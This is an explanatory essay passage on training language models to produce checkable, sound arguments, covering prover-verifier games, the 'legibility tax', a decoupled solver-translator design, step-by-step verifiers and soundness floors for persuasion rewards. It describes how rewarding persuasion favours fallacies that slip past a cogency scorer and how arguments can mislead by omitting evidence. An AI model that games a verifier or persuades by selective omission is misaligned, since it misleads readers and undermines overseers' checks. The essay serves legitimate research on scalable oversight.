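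Training a prover to write solutions that are easier to check made it less accurate, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call the legibility tax. The game produced a prover with about 60% accuracy, compared with 80% for one trained only to be correct. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) avoided most of this loss by splitting the task between two models. One learns to solve the problem, and the other, the translator, rewrites the solution so that the verifier can check it. The translator is penalised if it changes the answer, and it gets no reward for making a wrong answer convincing.

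The solver was right on 57.0% of test problems, and the translated solutions were right on 56.9%. A prover trained in the original way reached only 22.3% with the same small models. Kim and Lee point out that this prover couldn't reason privately before writing, which may explain part of its poor result. They didn't test whether people find the translations easier to check.

Dividing the work could suit arguments too. One model could gather the evidence on phone bans and decide what it supports. Another could then write for worried parents, rewarded for persuading them and penalised for any claim that isn't in the first model's notes. The persuasion reward would then not influence which claims the argument includes, though it could still affect which ones the writer emphasises.

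In mathematics, the reward can be based on a right answer, but most arguments don't have one. As an alternative, *Verify to Amplify* (2026) trains verifiers to check reasoning step by step, without waiting for the final answer. It assumes that each step can be judged from the problem and the steps before it. Such a verifier could reject Argument B's leap from a rise in marks to its cause, but it could not detect an invented trial.

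### What separate rewards leave unsolved

A developer can't interpret a soundness floor such as 0.6 without testing the scorer on arguments of known soundness. With matched sound and unsound versions of the same arguments, the developer can raise the floor until only a few unsound versions pass, then count how many sound ones fail. How to balance those two errors and how much persuasiveness to give up are value judgments. Where the evidence is weak, a strict floor should produce modest arguments that persuade few people, which a company that sells persuasion may see as a defect.

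Even a well-chosen floor works less well when the developer chooses from more arguments. Suppose half of a generator's arguments are fallacies that persuade better than any of its sound arguments, and the cogency scorer wrongly passes one fallacy in 20. If the developer generates 12 arguments and picks the most persuasive one that clears the floor, a fallacy wins about 26% of the time. With 100 arguments, that rises to about 92%, because only one fallacy has to get through. Rewarding persuasion therefore favors fallacies that the cogency scorer misses, so a separate scorer needs new tests during training and regular retraining on the errors it has missed. Prover–verifier games retrain the verifier in each round.

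Separate rewards also do little about evidence that an argument leaves out. None of the 11 misaligned strategies in the Old Bailey experiments covers omission, so a prosecutor could present only the incriminating items and describe each one accurately without being penalized. Someone arguing for a phone ban could likewise report six schools where marks rose and leave out six where they fell. The premises would all be true, and a scorer reading only the argument could not know about the other schools. An opponent with access to the same evidence could point them out, so a cogency reward may need a debate, or at least a search for contrary evidence, to penalize omissions.
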